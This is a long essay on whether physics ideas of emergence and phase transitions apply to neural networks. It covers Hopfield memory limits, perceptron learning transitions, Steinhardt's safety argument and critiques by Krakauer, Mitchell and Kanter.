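A uranium pile changes behaviour sharply, but someone who knows the theory can predict the change. For machine learning, Steinhardt needs a case that is both sharp and unpredictable, because he claims in the overview of his series that some failures "might manifest quickly enough that we can't safely wait" for them to occur. Gradual emergence would not support this claim. If the ability to deceive grew as slowly as the division of labour, researchers could study weak, clumsy versions of it first. His safety argument therefore depends on phase transitions, the narrower of his two terms, but most of the examples in his appendix illustrate only emergence, the broader one.

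### Findings that survive a change in kind

In "Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far", Steinhardt balances the rest of the series by arguing that well-chosen experiments on present systems can still reveal a lot about future ones, although current trends may not continue. *More Is Different for AI* presents this post as his biggest disagreement with the Philosophy view.

Steinhardt's clearest case is adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers discovered them in 2013. Deep learning had since gone through at least two qualitative changes, the arrival of broad pretraining and of few-shot learning, but as far as he knew, every neural network still had the weakness. The main partial remedy, training the network on such examples, had also stayed the same for every design.

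Another case is the amount of data a network needs. From about 2016, papers showed that a network trained beforehand on a large general dataset needs fewer examples to learn a new task, and that a larger and better general dataset reduces the number further. Steinhardt writes that, taken to its extreme, this meant a network with enough general data should learn from a handful of examples, which is what happened. But this is few-shot learning, the best of the four examples of emergence in his main post, where he presented it as an unexpected change that trends do not reveal. Both descriptions may be partly right. A careful Engineer could have half predicted few-shot learning from the falling need for examples, but hardly anyone foresaw that the trend would end in a model that learns from its prompt with no further training.

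He also forecasts how networks will behave in unfamiliar situations. On a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 10 (exactly what the designers intended), he puts present networks at about 8, provided the training data are reasonably varied and accuracy on familiar cases is high (around 97 per cent or more for a task with two possible answers). He says a network trained on American street scenes might misread French signs, but mostly by ignoring the text or substituting a similar-looking American sign. He expects this to hold as networks improve, which gives him hope about safety. If networks tend to generalise in only a few ways, fairly weak evidence about what people want should be enough to pick out the right one.

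For a longer record, Steinhardt turns to biology. The phage group studied viruses that infect bacteria when many biologists thought such things too simple to teach them much. The group found restriction enzymes, which became the basis of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod worked out how genes regulate one another by studying the bacterium *E. coli*. Such findings held from single-celled bacteria to humans, who have about 30 trillion cells. Steinhardt accepts that shared ancestry explains some of this, but he thinks the objection understates how unlikely the bet on simple organisms looked at the time. He adds that gene regulation works slightly differently in humans.

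One reader of that post raised a harder difficulty. The phage group already knew a good deal about humans when it looked in bacteria for mechanisms that humans might share. An alien biologist who had only *E. coli* to study might conclude that Earth's intelligent inhabitants reproduce by splitting in two and find their way by following chemical gradients. The reader argued that researchers who study today's networks to learn about much more capable ones are closer to the alien's position. Steinhardt writes that some mechanism always makes findings carry over, but that it is often obvious only in hindsight, so his explanation does not remove the difficulty.

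## The case that some neural networks have phases in the strict sense

For a few very simple networks, physicists can calculate which findings about small networks will hold for large ones, though nobody can yet do this in general. They describe the network as if it were a material, let the number of neurons go to infinity, and work out where its large-scale behaviour changes. A phase transition in one of these networks is a mathematical result with the same standing as the transition in the mean-field magnet.

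### A memory that behaves like a magnet

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether some of what brains can do arises simply from having many interacting neurons, as sound arises from many colliding molecules. Nearly any force between molecules produces sound waves, so he looked for abilities that would persist when he changed the details of his model neurons.

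The ability he found was retrieving a whole stored item from part of it. His example is a reference to a 1941 paper by Hendrik Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should return the whole reference from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", and an ideal one would work even with the misspelling "Vannier".

In the version that later theorists adopted, each of N neurons is in state +1 or −1, and a memory is a list of N such states, called a pattern. The connection between two neurons equals the number of stored patterns in which they agree minus the number in which they differ. To recall a pattern, the network starts in a damaged copy of it, and the neurons update one at a time in random order. Each neuron adds up the states of all the others, each multiplied by its connection to that neuron, and takes the sign of the total as its new state.

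Hopfield defined an energy for the network that falls whenever a neuron switches to the sign its inputs favour. Because no update can raise the energy and the network has a finite number of states, it must settle in a state where no single flip lowers the energy further. The energy is the same as that of a spin glass, an Ising magnet in which some couplings favour matching spins and others favour opposite spins, so that usually no arrangement satisfies them all. Hohm obtains the network from the spin glass simply by renaming spins as neurons and couplings as weights. Haim Sompolinsky, one of the physicists who took up the model, explains in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) that physicists usually know the couplings and look for the states of lowest energy, whereas Hopfield chose the states he wanted as memories and looked for couplings that would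 produce them.

With a single stored pattern, the network is equivalent to the mean-field magnet. A neuron counts as "up" when it matches the pattern and "down" when it does not, and the energy is lower when two neurons agree, by the same amount for every pair. The magnetisation becomes the overlap m, which is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for a state unrelated to the pattern. Temperature is randomness in the updates, which sometimes makes a neuron take the sign its inputs oppose. *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, by Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), starts from their earlier finding that the same holds for any fixed number of patterns in an infinite network. Below a critical temperature of 1, in their units, the network has one recall state for each pattern and one for its mirror image, and the overlap obeys m = tanh(m/T), the equation of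 the magnet. Below T = 0.46, the network also has stable mixtures of several patterns, which are false memories.

Hopfield's own evidence came from simulations of 30 and 100 neurons. With 30 neurons and 5 stored patterns, about 85 per cent of random starting states ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, and 10 per cent ended in stable states of no obvious meaning. When started from a stored pattern with up to 5 of its 30 neurons wrong, the network returned to that pattern more than 90 per cent of the time. Replacing every connection by its sign did limited damage, since a network of 100 neurons then made about as many errors with 9 patterns as the original did with 12. van Hemmen and Kuhn (1986) solved a family of such networks exactly and found that, with a suitable rule, the connections never need to change sign and the memory works as well as before.

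The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski ran Hopfield's network at a temperature above zero and added hidden neurons that do not represent any part of the data. They called the result a Boltzmann machine, and in 1983 they found a way to train it, though the method was too slow for most practical uses. *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* credits Pastur and Figotin with discovering Hopfield's model before he did, in 1977, as a simplified spin glass.

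### Where recall collapses

The control parameter for memory is the load a = P/N, the number of stored patterns divided by the number of neurons. A rough calculation suggests that recall should worsen only gradually as the load rises.

Suppose the network is exactly in one of its stored patterns and one neuron updates. The connections from this pattern push the neuron towards its correct state with a strength of 1, in suitable units. Every other pattern also pushes it, by an amount that depends on how closely that pattern matches the current one. Two random patterns of 1,000 neurons agree on about 500 of them, give or take 16, so each push has a typical size of 0.03 and a random sign. A hundred such pushes typically add up to about 0.32, which is √a for a load a of 0.1. The neuron goes wrong only if this noise opposes the correct push and exceeds 1. The chance of that is the area of a normal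 distribution's tail beyond 1/√a standard deviations.

This comes to 0.08 per cent at a load of 0.1, 0.36 per cent at 0.138 and 1.3 per cent at 0.2. Hopfield made a similar estimate but got 0.91 per cent for 10 patterns in 100 neurons. His neurons took the values 0 and 1, which doubles the effective load, and he pointed out that with +1 and −1 the network could store twice as many patterns at the same accuracy.

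What happens after the first update changes the picture. Neurons that have gone wrong weaken the correct push on the others. Their errors are also not random. A neuron goes wrong because the other patterns pushed it, so its new state agrees with those patterns better than the old one did, and their combined push on the remaining neurons grows. More neurons flip, and the noise grows again. Amit and colleagues calculated where this feedback ends. At zero temperature, their equations reduce to

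m = erf(m / (σ√2)) and σ = √a + √(2/π) · e^(−m²/2σ²)

σ is the size of the noise, and erf(x/√2) is the share of a normal distribution that lies within x standard deviations of its centre. The equation for m gives the overlap that results from a given amount of noise. In the equation for σ, √a is the noise at the first update, and the other term is the noise that errors add. Solving the two equations at several loads gives the following error rates.

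| Load a | Wrong neurons after the first update | Wrong neurons once the network settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| 0.12 | 0.19% | 0.34% |
| 0.138 | 0.36% | 1.6% |
| 0.20 | 1.3% | no recall |

At a load of 0.1 the feedback adds almost nothing. At 0.138 it multiplies the errors by more than four, and beyond that point the equations have no solution with a positive overlap. The overlap drops from 0.967 to zero. (Amit and colleagues give the error at the limit as 1.5 per cent.)

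Size can therefore produce a new ability abruptly, as Steinhardt claims it does in larger AI models. By this calculation, 900,000 neurons cannot hold 130,000 random patterns, because the load is 0.144, but a million neurons can, with an error rate below 1 per cent. However, size matters only through the load, so a network whose patterns increase in proportion to its neurons never crosses the limit. Anyone with the equations can calculate in advance where the ability will appear.

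Beyond the limit, the network freezes into a state that resembles none of the stored patterns. Amit and colleagues detect this state with an order parameter that Anderson and S. F. Edwards introduced for spin glasses in 1975. It measures how firmly each neuron holds its state, whatever that state is. The glassy state also exists below the limit, and for loads between 0.051 and 0.138 it has lower energy than the recall states. Recall in this range is therefore metastable, like water that stays liquid below 0 °C. The network still works as a memory because the energy barrier around each recall state grows in proportion to N.

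Below a load of 0.051, the recall states have the lowest energy. Cooling such a network takes it from the glassy state to the recall states in a first-order transition with latent heat, the energy a material releases or absorbs at a jump such as freezing. This is the network's strict transition by the free-energy definition, and at zero temperature it occurs at a load of 0.051. At the better-known limit of 0.138, a metastable state ceases to exist. That change is just as sharp in an infinite network, but the state of lowest energy stays the same.

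The capacity also depends on how accurate the recall must be. Before 1985, Weisbuch and Posner had proved that the patterns are exactly stable only if there are fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them. For a million neurons that is about 36,000 patterns, against 138,000 in the solution of Amit and colleagues. The two results are compatible because near the higher limit the network recalls every pattern with a few errors.

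The value 0.138 is approximate. To average over all possible sets of random patterns, Amit and colleagues used the replica method, which calculates with several copies of the system and then treats the number of copies as if it could shrink to zero. The simplest version, which treats all the copies alike, gives a slightly negative entropy at zero temperature. This is impossible because entropy here is the logarithm of a number of states. Amit and colleagues expected a more careful treatment to leave most of their results intact and perhaps raise the limit a little.

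Small networks do not show the storage limit clearly. When Hopfield simulated 100 neurons storing 15 patterns, about half the patterns were recalled with fewer than 5 errors, and the rest changed into something quite different. He expected the same split at all large sizes, but in an infinite network either every pattern survives or none does. Amit and colleagues say their limit agrees with his estimate of around 0.15 patterns per neuron. The agreement is probably partly luck, since his network was small and its neurons, by his own account, stored half as much as theirs.

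The limit applies to random patterns stored using Hopfield's way of setting the connections. *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* describes a training procedure that lets networks of the same type store exponentially many patterns.

### A rule that a network learns all at once

Hopfield's network stores particular items, whereas most modern networks must learn a general rule from examples. Physicists study this kind of learning with the teacher–student perceptron. A perceptron is a single artificial neuron with N inputs and N weights that outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. The teacher is a perceptron with hidden weights. An experimenter draws inputs at random, labels each with the teacher's output, and looks for another perceptron, the student, that gives the same outputs. In the version that has a sharp transition, every weight is +1 or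 −1, so there are 2^N possible students.

More examples eliminate more students. How fast they disappear depends on their overlap R with the teacher, which is 1 if all the weights agree and 0 if half of them do. Two quantities compete:

- **Entropy:** The number of students with overlap R is about e^(N·s(R)). Here s(R) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and p = (1 + R)/2 is the share of weights that agree. Most students have an overlap near zero, and only one has an overlap of 1.
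- **Elimination:** A student and the teacher disagree on a random input with probability arccos(R)/π, the angle between their weights as a fraction of 180 degrees. Each example therefore multiplies the expected number of surviving students by 1 − arccos(R)/π.

After αN examples, the expected number of surviving students with overlap R is about

e^(N · [s(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)])

The bracket changes smoothly as examples accumulate, but it is multiplied by N, so when N is large, a slightly positive bracket means an enormous number of survivors and a slightly negative one means practically none. The bracket reaches zero when α equals s(R) divided by −ln(1 − arccos(R)/π).

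| Overlap R | Share of new inputs the student gets wrong | Entropy s(R) | −ln(1 − arccos(R)/π) | Examples per weight needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.562 | 0.405 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.423 | 0.292 | 1.45 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.325 | 0.229 | 1.42 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 0.199 | 0.155 | 1.28 |

The last students to be eliminated, at about 1.45 examples per weight, have an overlap near 0.7 with the teacher. Students closer to the teacher have already been eliminated by then. No example can eliminate the teacher itself, so it is the only candidate left, and the error on new inputs falls from about 25 per cent to zero in one step.

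When the weights are discrete, even a student very close to the teacher is easy to eliminate. With 10,000 weights, a student that differs from the teacher in only one disagrees with it on about 0.64 per cent of random inputs. Over 14,500 examples it should make about 92 mistakes, and one is enough to eliminate it. No student can be closer to the teacher than this without matching it exactly. If weights can take any value, students can be as close to the teacher as one likes, and the error can shrink gradually. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found both behaviours in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990). When the weights vary continuously and the training error is a smooth function of them, the error on new inputs eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, but when the weights are discrete, it can jump to zero.

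### From approximation to proof

The value 1.45 is too high because it comes from the average number of surviving wrong students, which a few unusual sets of examples can raise a lot. If one set in a thousand left a million wrong students and the others left none, the average would be a thousand. But if the average is far below 1, almost no set of examples can leave a wrong student, so 1.45 is still a valid upper bound.

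Mathematicians proved upper bounds on the threshold. In *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Baum and Lyuu proved that 2.0821 examples per weight are enough to rule out every network except the teacher, with probability approaching 1 as the network grows. In *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Lyuu and Rivin lowered the bound to 1.44797, the maximum of the ratio in the table, and checked it numerically for networks of up to 1,000,002 weights.

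Physicists had already put the transition lower, near 1.25. Györgyi, and Sompolinsky and his co-authors, calculated this figure for the typical case in 1990 using the replica method. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, reports that computer searches through every possible student, for networks of up to 32 weights, gave results consistent with it. But the replica method relied on exchanging two limits, which nobody had justified.

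Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal errors and phase transitions in high-dimensional generalized linear models*, closed this gap after almost thirty years. They proved that the replica formulas are correct for a broad class of models that includes this perceptron. This establishes that the binary perceptron has a phase transition in the strict sense. They place the jump at about 1.249, a value they computed numerically from the proven formula without formally bounding the error.

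The physicists' approach also revealed a jump in error that the usual theory in computer science did not. Statistical learning theory bounds the error of a trained model by roughly the number of weights divided by the number of examples, whatever the data and the rule being learned. This bound is correct, but it falls smoothly as examples are added. For a binary perceptron with N weights, it guarantees perfect learning only once there are on the order of N^(3/2) examples, as Haussler and colleagues point out. With 10,000 weights, that is around a million examples, although about 12,500 are enough.

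Their other examples show that a sudden transition depends on the rule being learned as well as on the learner. Suppose each candidate rule is "answer yes if all the variables in this list are yes", for some list drawn from a million variables. If the correct answer is always yes, each random example rules out every list containing a variable that is no in that example. This eliminates about half of the remaining variables. After 15 examples about 30 remain, and a list of all 30 would still give the wrong answer nearly every time. After 25 examples probably none remain, in which case the learner is always right. But if the correct answer is always no, the error falls gradually, as a power law, although the candidate rules and the inputs are the same. Haussler and colleagues also show that one learning curve can contain several jumps when the candidate rules cluster around several different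 error rates.

A learner may fail to find the rule even when it has enough examples to identify it. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung reported that, for intermediate numbers of examples, the state of perfect generalisation coexists with a metastable spin-glass state, in which a learner can get stuck. Barbier and colleagues studied approximate message passing, an efficient method whose progress in an infinite system can be tracked exactly with a pair of equations. The method reaches the best possible accuracy if the equations settle on the best solution, but for some amounts of data they settle on a worse one. Earlier physicists had argued that sampling and optimisation methods, which include ordinary training, would do no better, but Barbier and colleagues left open whether that is right.

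### What the calculations assume

Barbier and colleagues assume that the numbers in the inputs are independent and random, that the size of the network and the number of examples go to infinity together, and that the learner is given both the form of the rule and the distribution of its weights. Infinite size is the least troubling assumption, since language models have billions of weights or more and real magnets are finite too.

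The assumptions about data and rules matter much more. Text does not consist of independent random numbers, and nobody can write down the rule that a language model has to learn or tell the model its form. The example of the lists shows that changing only the correct answer can turn a jump into a gradual improvement, so a proof about random inputs cannot establish whether a language model will learn, say, arithmetic in one step. The jump in the perceptron also requires weights restricted to two values, whereas developers normally train language models with weights that vary almost continuously. For smooth networks of that kind, the same theory predicts gradual improvement once there are many examples, although it does not rule out an earlier jump.

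Many of these calculations also assume equilibrium. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) treats training as a random process that ends in a Gibbs distribution, where the probability of a set of weights depends only on its training error and a temperature, not on where training began or what path it took. This makes the problem solvable because one can count the possible solutions instead of following the training process.

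Real training does not obviously fit this description. A developer starts a network with random weights, adjusts them for a limited number of steps and then stops. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, draws learning as a downward path through a landscape of errors over many weights, adapting a drawing from a 2020 review of the statistical mechanics of deep learning by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues. A system in equilibrium keeps no trace of its starting point, but a network that stops partway down one path does, and in that sense it is far from equilibrium.

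In Hopfield's network at a load of 0.1, an equilibrium calculation that looks only for the lowest energy finds the glassy state and no memory, but a real network that starts near a stored pattern recalls it with an error of 0.10 per cent. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) gives a newer example from networks with random, asymmetric connections. When the strength of each neuron's connection to itself crosses a critical value, dense clusters of stable states appear. They are a small minority of all the stable states, so a calculation of typical states misses them, but some algorithms can find them. A trained network's behaviour depends on which solutions training reaches, and these may change at a different point from the typical ones, or not change sharply at all.

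Results from simple models do sometimes carry over. In double descent, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes, AI, and the convergence of knowledge fields* reports that physicists first identified the effect in perceptrons, and it later turned up in deep networks. Ganguli gives another example, which explains why training seldom gets stuck. In a landscape of a billion dimensions, a flat point is a minimum only if the ground rises in every dimension. This is extremely unlikely unless the point is already near the bottom, so at nearly every other flat point some direction still leads down. This argument comes from the physics of disordered materials and does not depend on a phase transition.

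Researchers disagree about how closely today's language models resemble the solvable networks. Hohm calls the connection between deep networks and Hopfield's network loose. Ganguli considers the transformer, the design behind current language models, closely related to a modified Hopfield network. Physicists have since calculated a transition for a simplified model of attention, the transformer's central component. But the Hopfield network and the perceptron each have an order parameter called the overlap, a single number that shows which phase the system is in. William Bialek, a physicist at Princeton, wants claims of emergence in current AI to identify an equivalent. He told Physics Today that such claims have to specify "what's the order parameter, and what is it that's emerged?"

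## The case that the physics words do not fit language models

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) contains a broader version of Bialek's demand. David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell study complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, and John Krakauer is a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins. They say AI researchers call an ability emergent when a score jumps as models grow, or when nobody trained the model for it. They think most of these claims have little to do with any technical sense of the word, and that familiar terms such as learning, inference and compression would describe the findings well enough.

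### A shorter description

Krakauer and colleagues say a system shows emergence when its parts reorganise in a way that allows a new coarse-graining, and so a shorter description that still predicts the system's behaviour. The few large-scale quantities in that description "screen off" the details, which means that someone who knows those quantities would not predict any better by knowing the details too. For example, a simulation of a liquid's molecules has to track the position and momentum of every particle, while fluid dynamics uses bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass. They think this is what "different" means in Anderson's title, and that almost all the writing on language models has lost that meaning.

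This is stricter than calling any qualitative change emergent if it comes from a quantitative one, and it makes sudden jumps irrelevant. The step from molecules to fluids needs no abrupt change. A half-written program may do nothing until the programmer adds the last control loop, then suddenly work, without anything emergent happening.

Accuracy scores alone are not enough to establish that a language model has entered a new phase. Krakauer and colleagues cite the rise in accuracy on three-digit addition from 8 to 80 per cent between models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and one network might store a separate answer for nearly every pair. Another might add column by column, which takes only 200 cases (ten digits times ten digits, with or without a carry). Both could show the same rise in scores between the same two sizes. But only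 the second has a carry, and someone who knew the carry and the two digits in a column could predict that column of the answer without looking at any weights. An experimenter who switched the carry on inside the network should see that digit go up by one. Krakauer and colleagues want internal evidence of this kind before anyone claims a new phase.

### Five conditions

They list five conditions and say that the word usually applies when at least some of them hold.

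| Condition | What it requires | Evidence from neural networks, as they judge it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling | More parts of the same kind produce a new internal organisation with a simpler description | Syntax inside a language model is a candidate; jumps in test scores are not enough |
| Criticality | The system changes rapidly as a control variable changes, and a new description fits the result | Reorganised weights in one type of network are persuasive; double descent is not |
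| Compression | The system uses a compressed internal representation to work better | A board inside a network trained on Othello moves is a possible case |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" in which to encode regularities | Units for abstractions in transformers are among the better cases |
| Generalisation | What the system learns on one task helps it with others | Language models that forecast physical-style time series provide some support |

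They reject double descent because ordinary linear regression also shows it under suitable conditions. But they find a related result by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard, unpublished at the time, more persuasive. In a convolutional network (a design used mostly for images), the peak in the error coincides with a change in how the learned weights vary together. The strengths of the patterns of variation stop following an exponential curve, which falls off quickly, and start following a power law, which has no natural cut-off. Here a change in performance comes with a change in internal organisation, as they require.

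They think the best candidate in a language model comes from a study by Angelica Chen and colleagues, who found that a sudden drop in the model's error accompanies the appearance of an internal representation of syntax. A few collective variables seem to describe what many parts of the model are doing, as they do for a flock of birds.

Krakauer and colleagues are less consistent about Othello. A transformer trained only on lists of legal moves formed an internal representation of the board. They first describe this representation as causally relevant, but a few sentences later say there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict moves. They also cite an analysis that found a large "bag of heuristics" instead of a compact model. The experiment did not vary the model's size, so even strong evidence that the network uses the representation would not support the claim that size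 brings new abilities.

The evidence on generalisation is mixed. Language models can predict how mathematical systems will change over time without extra training for the task, but several abilities that researchers had called emergent later proved fragile. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent capabilities is provocative and incomplete. They set a higher standard for emergent intelligence, which they define as doing more with less. For example, physicists extended the inverse-square law by analogy from gravity to electric charge and sound. A calculator performs many functions efficiently but cannot draw such analogies.

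### Knowledge out and knowledge in

In a crystal, a very large number of simple, nearly identical parts produces structure without design or selection. That is how quartz comes to generate a voltage under pressure. Krakauer and colleagues call this knowledge-out emergence. In organisms, brains, economies and language models, the structure comes largely from a complicated environment, and learning or evolution adjusts each part individually. The researchers call this knowledge-in emergence and think claims of it need more evidence, because training or evolution may already explain what the system can do.

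They suspect that training on enormous amounts of text may in effect program a language model, and they would hardly call a programmed ability emergent. The more the text contains about the world, the weaker the case for emergence. In the extreme, the model's internals would match every detail of the text, and there would be no shorter description to find.

But their own examples of knowledge-in emergence include recalling a whole memory from a fragment, for which they cite Hopfield's 1982 paper. The designer of a Hopfield network writes every pattern into the connections with a fixed formula, which is close to programming. The formula contains no instruction for repairing damaged patterns, which the neurons do together. In a very large network, this ability fails abruptly when the number of stored patterns passes a limit. Knowledge-in systems can therefore have emergent abilities, as Krakauer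 and colleagues accept, and sharp transitions too. Their objection is strong only against abilities whose answers the training text more or less supplies. Three-digit addition is one of those if the network stores the answers, but probably isn't if it has learned to carry.

The distinction also weakens Steinhardt's argument less than his borrowed title suggests, because he had already chosen a knowledge-in science as the closest match for machine learning. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, he wrote that emergence is most common in self-organising systems such as biology and economics, although it can occur in something as simple as melting ice. Krakauer and colleagues agree with him about the type of system, but he expects more new behaviour as a result, while they require stronger evidence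 for claims of emergence.

Both moves seem reasonable, but Steinhardt's has a drawback, because biology provides examples of new abilities but not the theory of critical points. A physicist can describe a magnet with one number because its spins are interchangeable, so an average loses nothing of interest. Evolution and training give each part its own job, and an average over the neurons of a brain would lose nearly everything. Steinhardt did propose a test of whether machine learning has laws of its own in *Appendix More Is Different in Other Domains*, from 2022. He said a strong indicator would be whether researchers uncover important, robust phenomena within five years, and whether these survive repeated phase transitions. He was optimistic, and the deadline falls in 2027.

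### Whether scale is one quantity

Krakauer and colleagues object that, unlike the temperature of a magnet, "scale" on the horizontal axis of a language-model graph only looks like a single number. It stands for a body of text whose words depend on one another in complicated ways, billions of interacting parameters that change during training, or both. They also doubt that abilities have distinct phases, since some of the jumps in ability become gradual under finer scoring.

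In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, shares some of this doubt, although he thinks that language models' abilities are genuinely emergent. He points out that in physics, as in the mean-field magnet, size is a precondition for a transition and not the variable that drives it.

A quantity with many dimensions can still be a control variable. A hundred random patterns in a Hopfield network of 1,000 neurons amount to 100,000 choices of +1 or −1. In a large network, recall depends on these choices only through the load, the ratio of patterns to neurons, because the details average out. Text isn't random, and its details sometimes matter, since the size at which a model acquires an ability varies with its training data. So the objection is best read as a request for evidence that the details average out, as physicists have for the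 patterns in a Hopfield network.

There is evidence that a short description can predict one property of language models, their loss. Havlík quotes Kaplan and colleagues, who found in 2020 that the scaling laws for loss hold over more than six orders of magnitude, while the shape of the network matters much less. Kaplan and colleagues compared these laws to the ideal gas law, which also ignores most details of the particles. If emergence means a short description that predicts, this smooth law is a better candidate than any of the jumps, because a few numbers predict the loss without anyone examining the weights. AI researchers use the word in nearly the opposite way. The law wouldn't fully satisfy Krakauer and colleagues, though, since it describes a family of models and leaves open what happens inside any of them.

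### One spin and one node

Ido Kanter, a physicist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues in *More is different in AI* (*Physica A*, 2026) that physical systems and AI models both break symmetries. For information, however, he argues that Anderson's slogan holds in AI but not in physics, where more is the same.

In the mean-field magnet at half its critical temperature, a given spin points in the majority direction 98 per cent of the time. Watching one spin for a while is therefore enough to work out the state of the whole magnet, and watching more spins adds nothing. In a spin glass, each spin freezes in its own direction, and observing one spin or many does not reveal the state of the rest. Kanter argues that a single node in a trained network carries information about the network's whole task, and that this information grows with the number of nodes because they cooperate. Bar-Ilan University's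 *What Can Physics Teach Us About AI?* (2026) attributes the difference to learning, which makes the parts specialise.

In separate experiments, reported in *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, Rosner, Gross, Kanter and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what information single nodes carry. They trained BERT-6, a small six-layer transformer, to fill in missing tokens (words or pieces of words) in 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. The attention component of its last layer has 768 output nodes, in twelve groups of 64 called heads. They froze the network up to that point and trained a classifier to predict the missing token from the 768 nodes. Then they silenced all but a chosen few nodes and counted how many of the roughly 28,000 different tokens in the test text the classifier still got right at least once.

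| Active nodes | Tokens recognised | Average accuracy on those tokens | Score from guessing among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 node | 3.7 | 40.5% | 27% |
| 2 nodes | 8.1 | 23.3% | 12% |
| 1 head (64 nodes) | 3,507 | 4.3% | 0.03% |
| 2 heads | 9,867 | 9.3% | 0.01% |
| 4 heads | 18,061 | 20.9% | 0.006% |
| 12 heads | 23,188 | 36.5% | 0.004% |

Accuracy falls until about 12 nodes are active and rises after that. Rosner and colleagues call this turning point a crossover, though physicists use the word in a different sense. They found the same pattern when they retrained the network to sort sentences into 64 categories, with the turning point at six nodes.

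The training procedure does not assign particular tokens to particular heads, yet each head ends up with its own subset. If all twelve heads started with identical weights and training involved no randomness, they would remain identical and the network would learn almost nothing. Rosner and colleagues therefore describe the division of labour as spontaneous symmetry breaking. That fits the general definition, because the training rules are the same for every head and the trained heads differ. But a magnet is symmetric above its critical temperature and loses that symmetry when it cools below it. In BERT-6, the random starting weights make the heads different before training begins, and nobody varied a control parameter, so the experiment gives no evidence of a phase transition.

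The results for single nodes are also weaker than they look. With one node active, the classifier answers nearly every question with one of the same three or four tokens, and Rosner and colleagues report that only about 3 per cent of those answers are right. They also calculate the guessing score from the average number of tokens, as 1/3.7, or 27 per cent. But nodes differ in how many tokens they recognise, and that raises the average guessing score. If six nodes recognised one, two, three, four, five and six tokens and only guessed among them, their scores would average 41 per cent, although 1 divided by the average number of tokens is only 29 per cent. This could explain some of the gap between 40.5 and 27 per cent, depending on how much the nodes vary and how Rosner and colleagues took the average. A comparison with an untrained network is more convincing. In the sentence-sorting task,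 an untrained network picks about two categories however many nodes are active, so the nodes do gain something from training.

The heads provide much stronger evidence, since 4.3 per cent over 3,507 tokens is around 150 times the guessing score. But the claim that nodes together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone is weaker evidence of cooperation than it seems, because accuracy can exceed that sum when nodes only pool their information. If four people each know one digit of a four-digit code, each alone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it, but together they always get it right. Their success is 250 times the sum of their separate chances, although each contributed only one digit. Rosner and colleagues note that they tested a single pre-trained architecture with a small training set and one classification task, and that the result needs to be confirmed on other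 tasks and datasets.

If Kanter is right, his finding supports the critics more than his title suggests. One number can stand for a whole magnet because its spins all carry the same information. That sameness makes emergence possible, in the sense that Krakauer and colleagues care about. If every node carries something different, removing any node loses part of the task, and the network has no short description at the level of nodes.

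### Which sense of emergence each side needs

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, classify kinds of emergence without using surprise as a criterion. Their scheme can be applied to neural networks, which they do not discuss.

Their basic requirement is a map from detailed states to summary states such that running the detailed system and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then running the simpler theory. Predicting the Earth's orbit from its centre of mass passes this test, because the prediction doesn't require following the planet's atoms. The adding network would pass if its internal carry always matched the school rule. For 247 + 385, the rule carries 1 from the last column because 7 + 5 is 12, so an experimenter who ran the network and read off its carry should also find 1.

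Carroll and Parola then classify emergence by how the two levels connect. In local emergence, each large-scale part consists of a specific group of small parts, as when physicists replace blocks of neighbouring spins with their average. In nonlocal emergence, large-scale quantities depend on widely scattered parts. Their examples include mental states, which no localised group of neurons contains. In augmented emergence, the large-scale theory has variables that the small-scale state does not determine at all.

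This last kind is close to traditional strong emergence, which the philosopher Jessica Wilson, in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024), considers incompatible with a purely physical world. Nobody in the argument over language models needs strong emergence, because a trained network's output follows by ordinary arithmetic from its weights, its input and any random numbers used in choosing words. Nothing at the large scale can therefore be independent of the small scale.

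Havlík needs only the weakest kind of emergence. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if nobody can derive it except by simulating the system. Havlík argues that nobody can infer a network's abilities from the behaviour of its individual neurons, and that the only way to find out what it will be able to do is to train it. This may be true of today's language models, but Bedau's definition is too broad, because it also covers the output of an untrained network with random weights, which has no abilities to explain. Havlík's claim is also false of neural networks in general, since Amit and colleagues derived the recall of a Hopfield network on paper. Carroll and Parola add that it is hard to tell whether a property is impossible to derive or just hasn't been derived yet.

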